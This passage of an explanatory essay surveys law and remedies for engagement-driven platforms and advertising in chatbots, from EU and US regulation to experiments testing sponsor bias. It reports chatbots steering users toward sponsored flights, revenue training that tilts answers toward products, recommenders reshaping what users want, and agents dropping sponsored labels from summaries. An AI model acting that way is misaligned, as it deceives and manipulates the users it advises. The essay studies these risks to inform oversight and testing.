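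The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this rule through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. Legislators wrote these rules for platforms that spread material to the public, and it is uncertain how far the rules cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

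The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the gaps in the law, including those on addictive design, misleading interfaces and unfair personalisation. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not protect anyone soon.

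In the United States, families, schools and state governments have sued social media companies. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have focused on features such as endless scrolling and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The companies disputed the verdict, and it does not decide the thousands of similar claims. Chatbot companies face lawsuits too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her case against Character.AI over her son's death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

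Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm that no legislator foresaw, but they are slow and usually begin after someone has been hurt. A jury also has to decide whether a product injured one person, which is a different question from whether its ranking system changed what users want.

### Separating advice from sales

A company can have one model write the answer and another choose the advertisement, so that the first has no information about who paid. OpenAI describes its system this way. Children's television in America has a similar rule. Since 1974 the FCC has required a clear separation between programmes and commercials, and it bars a programme's hosts and characters from delivering the commercials. A companion chatbot that recommended a snack to a child would be doing much the same thing as a host who delivered a commercial.

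In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a chatbot's answers fixed and varied only where the advertisement appeared. They collected more than 18,000 judgements on 258 conversations. People tended to dislike the most visible positions, and they preferred labelled advertisements nearer the end. Advertisers would therefore have to accept less attention as well as less influence over the answer.

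The main objection to separating ads from a chatbot's answers is that the separation may be incomplete. If someone asks how to sleep better, a chatbot can suggest an earlier bedtime or a new mattress, but only the mattress gives the chatbot's company much to advertise. Training the chatbot to increase revenue could make it favour answers about products, even if it had no information about which brands had paid for ads.

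### Changing what the system maximises

A platform could ask users whether they want to see particular posts, train a model to predict their answers, and rank the feed by those predictions. In the experiment on Twitter, the posts in such a feed expressed less anger. Users would have to spend time answering questions, and the platform would probably lose some engagement and advertising revenue.

Critics may call this paternalistic. Suppose a woman tells her video app that she wants documentaries, but watches celebrity gossip every evening. If the app shows her documentaries, it favours one of her preferences over another, and someone has to decide which is better. She may also have exaggerated her interest in documentaries because it sounded respectable. But ranking by engagement also favours some of her preferences, the ones she finds hardest to resist. Letting her choose the ranking, and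 change it whenever she likes, seems less paternalistic than having a company or a regulator choose for her.

Being able to choose between recommendation algorithms protects users only if they can tell which one serves them best. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in a laboratory with lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how well they suited each participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. After ten rounds with each, participants were willing to pay for the first algorithm on average, but the amount they offered had little to do with how much they stood to gain. Real users have an even harder task, because nobody tells them what each algorithm is designed to do.

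Another remedy is to reward a system only for short-term results, so that it gains less by changing its users. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-horizon recommender got about 24 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon one. The main objection is that a short horizon rewards clickbait and stops a company from training on outcomes that take months to appear, such as whether people are glad they used the service. A limit on training would also have to cover how engineers choose between versions, since choosing them by their long-term results can bring the long horizon back.

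### Testing from outside

Outsiders can test some of this without a company's help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment with twelve models. It estimated the models' general tendency to favour sponsors, the α in Wu and colleagues' formula, at 0.81, close to the original 0.86. It then tested several short requests that a customer could add, and the most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table makes it harder for a chatbot to leave out the cheaper flight, but customers have to think of asking, and a company could instruct its chatbot to slant the table too.

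Testing takes money and skill, and the results go out of date when a company changes its model. Tests with invented customers can show what a chatbot recommends, but not whether real people follow the advice or come to want different things. Using AI in place of people's judgement is also risky. When Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models which placement of an advertisement people would prefer, even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two options appeared in the opposite order.

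Testers will also have to examine advertising that no person sees. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studied tools that supply ads to AI agents, which may search for products on someone's behalf. It checked for five kinds of disclosure, including a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity and separation from unpaid results. If an agent receives the label but omits it from its summary, the customer will see what looks like impartial advice, even though the advertiser disclosed everything.
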